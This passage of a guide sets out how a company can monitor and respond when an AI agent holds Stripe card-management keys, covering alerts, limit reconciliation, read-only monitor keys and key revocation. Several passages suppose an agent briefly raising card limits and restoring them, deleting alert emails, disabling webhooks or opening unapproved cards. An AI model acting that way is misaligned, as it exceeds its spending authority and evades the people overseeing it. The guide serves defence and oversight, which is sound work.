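The log is also new. It has covered API keys since April 2026, according to Stripe's *Adds programmatic access to account activity logs* (2026), but cards only since 9 October. For some accounts it may leave out key rotations. Stripe's Java documentation page *V2IamApiKeyRotatedEvent* describes an event for rotated keys, but the public event lists don't include it, so a company shouldn't count on receiving it. Someone should check the dashboard's list of live keys every week or so.

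Two other log entries are worth an alert. `api_key_viewed` means a user revealed a live key in the dashboard, which should almost never happen. `issuing_card_sensitive_details_viewed` means a person or program looked up a card's number, security code or PIN, which is normal when the broker hands over a single-use card and suspicious at other times.

Approved changes trigger the same events as unapproved ones. To avoid false alarms, the monitoring program should check each event against the approval record and alert someone only when there is no matching entry.

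It should also use Stripe's ordinary webhook events, which include the card's details. With "thin" events, covered in a separate edition of Stripe's *Types of events*, the program has to fetch either the full event or the card's current state. Fetching the current state is risky because if an agent raises its limit only briefly, the program may fetch the card after the limit is back at $200 and find nothing wrong.

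The monitoring program needs its own read-only restricted key, with permissions such as `activity_logs_read` and `issuing_card_read`. It can use `webhook_read` to check daily that nobody has disabled or redirected its webhooks. Alerts should go to a phone or inbox that no agent controls, since an agent with access to the finance team's mailbox could delete them.

### Comparing live limits with the approved total

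Alerts can fail, so once a day the monitoring program should also add up the limits on all cards and compare the total with what the company approved. In this invented example, the company has approved two cards with limits totalling $250 a month:

| Card | Approved per month | Live setting | Live total over 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office purchases | $200 | $200 a month | $200 |
| Software subscription | $50 | $50 a day | $1,550 |
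| Unknown card | $0 | None, so Stripe's default of $500 a day applies | $15,500 |
| Total | $250 | | $17,250 |

The program has to convert every limit to the same period, or it will miss the change to the subscription card's limit, where the amount is still $50. It should count frozen cards and leave out only cancelled ones. If someone has removed a card's limit, the program should report that card as unlimited.

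This total excludes the cardholder limit, which would hold actual spending to $3,000. If the program applied that limit first, it would report $3,000 whether the agent had opened one extra card or fifty, so it should compare cardholder limits separately.

The program should compare each card with its approved settings as well as checking the total limit, because an agent could lower one card's limit by $100 and raise another's by the same amount. It can also add up the month's purchases, because a $1,500 purchase on a $200 card stays in the records even if the agent raises the limit to make it and then restores the limit.

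The approved figures and the logs belong in a separate cloud account that neither the agent nor the broker can write to. Stripe's permissions reference lists only read requests for the activity log, so an agent with an API key apparently can't edit Stripe's own copy. But Stripe deletes entries after six months, and the company may need them for longer. The monitoring program should be able to add to the company's copy but not delete from it.

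### When a limit changes without approval

If a limit has changed and nobody approved it, the person who gets the alert should work in this order:

1. Expire the management key immediately, with no grace period.
2. Freeze the cards.
3. Stop any more money from reaching them.
4. List everything that the key created or changed.

Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* recommends rotating keys as soon as something looks abnormal and investigating at the same time, so the responder doesn't need proof of theft before rotating them.

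Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys* advises leaving a compromised key active long enough to test its replacement. This makes sense for a key that takes customers' payments, because cutting it off stops sales, but it is bad advice for a broker's key that something is already using to raise limits, since most companies can do without the broker for a few hours.

The matrix shows which other credentials can create or change cards, and the responder should expire those too. If the website still runs on a secret key, expiring that key stops sales, so the company has to weigh lost orders against the money the agent could spend. The company can avoid this choice by giving the website a restricted key without card permissions before any incident.

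Freezing the cards first is reasonable when a key has leaked but may not have been used. After an unapproved change, someone is probably using the key and could undo the freeze.

Expiring the key also disables the broker's `freeze_card` operation, so a person has to freeze the cards in the dashboard, using a computer that no agent controls. They should freeze every active card, including any they don't recognise. A company with its own authorization service can set the alert to make that service decline all purchases. This takes effect before anyone can respond to the alert, and an agent with only the broker's key shouldn't be able to reverse it.

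To stop the funding, the responder turns off automatic top-ups, cancels any that haven't arrived and tells colleagues not to refill the balance.

The responder investigates only after deleting the key. The key's request log remains available, and the successful POST requests in it are the ones that created or changed something. The responder then cancels new cards, deactivates new cardholders and restores the old limits.

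If the change isn't in the log, it was made with another credential, possibly an administrator's dashboard login. The activity log records who or what made each change, so it should show which login was used. The company then has to reset that person's password and end their sessions.

Stripe also advises rotating all other secret and restricted keys, and rotating them again if the investigation finds how the key leaked. The new broker key should go through the matrix before anyone unfreezes the agent's card.

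A company can rehearse all this in a sandbox. One person raises a test card's limit without telling the others, then times how long it takes for the alert to arrive and for someone to expire the key.
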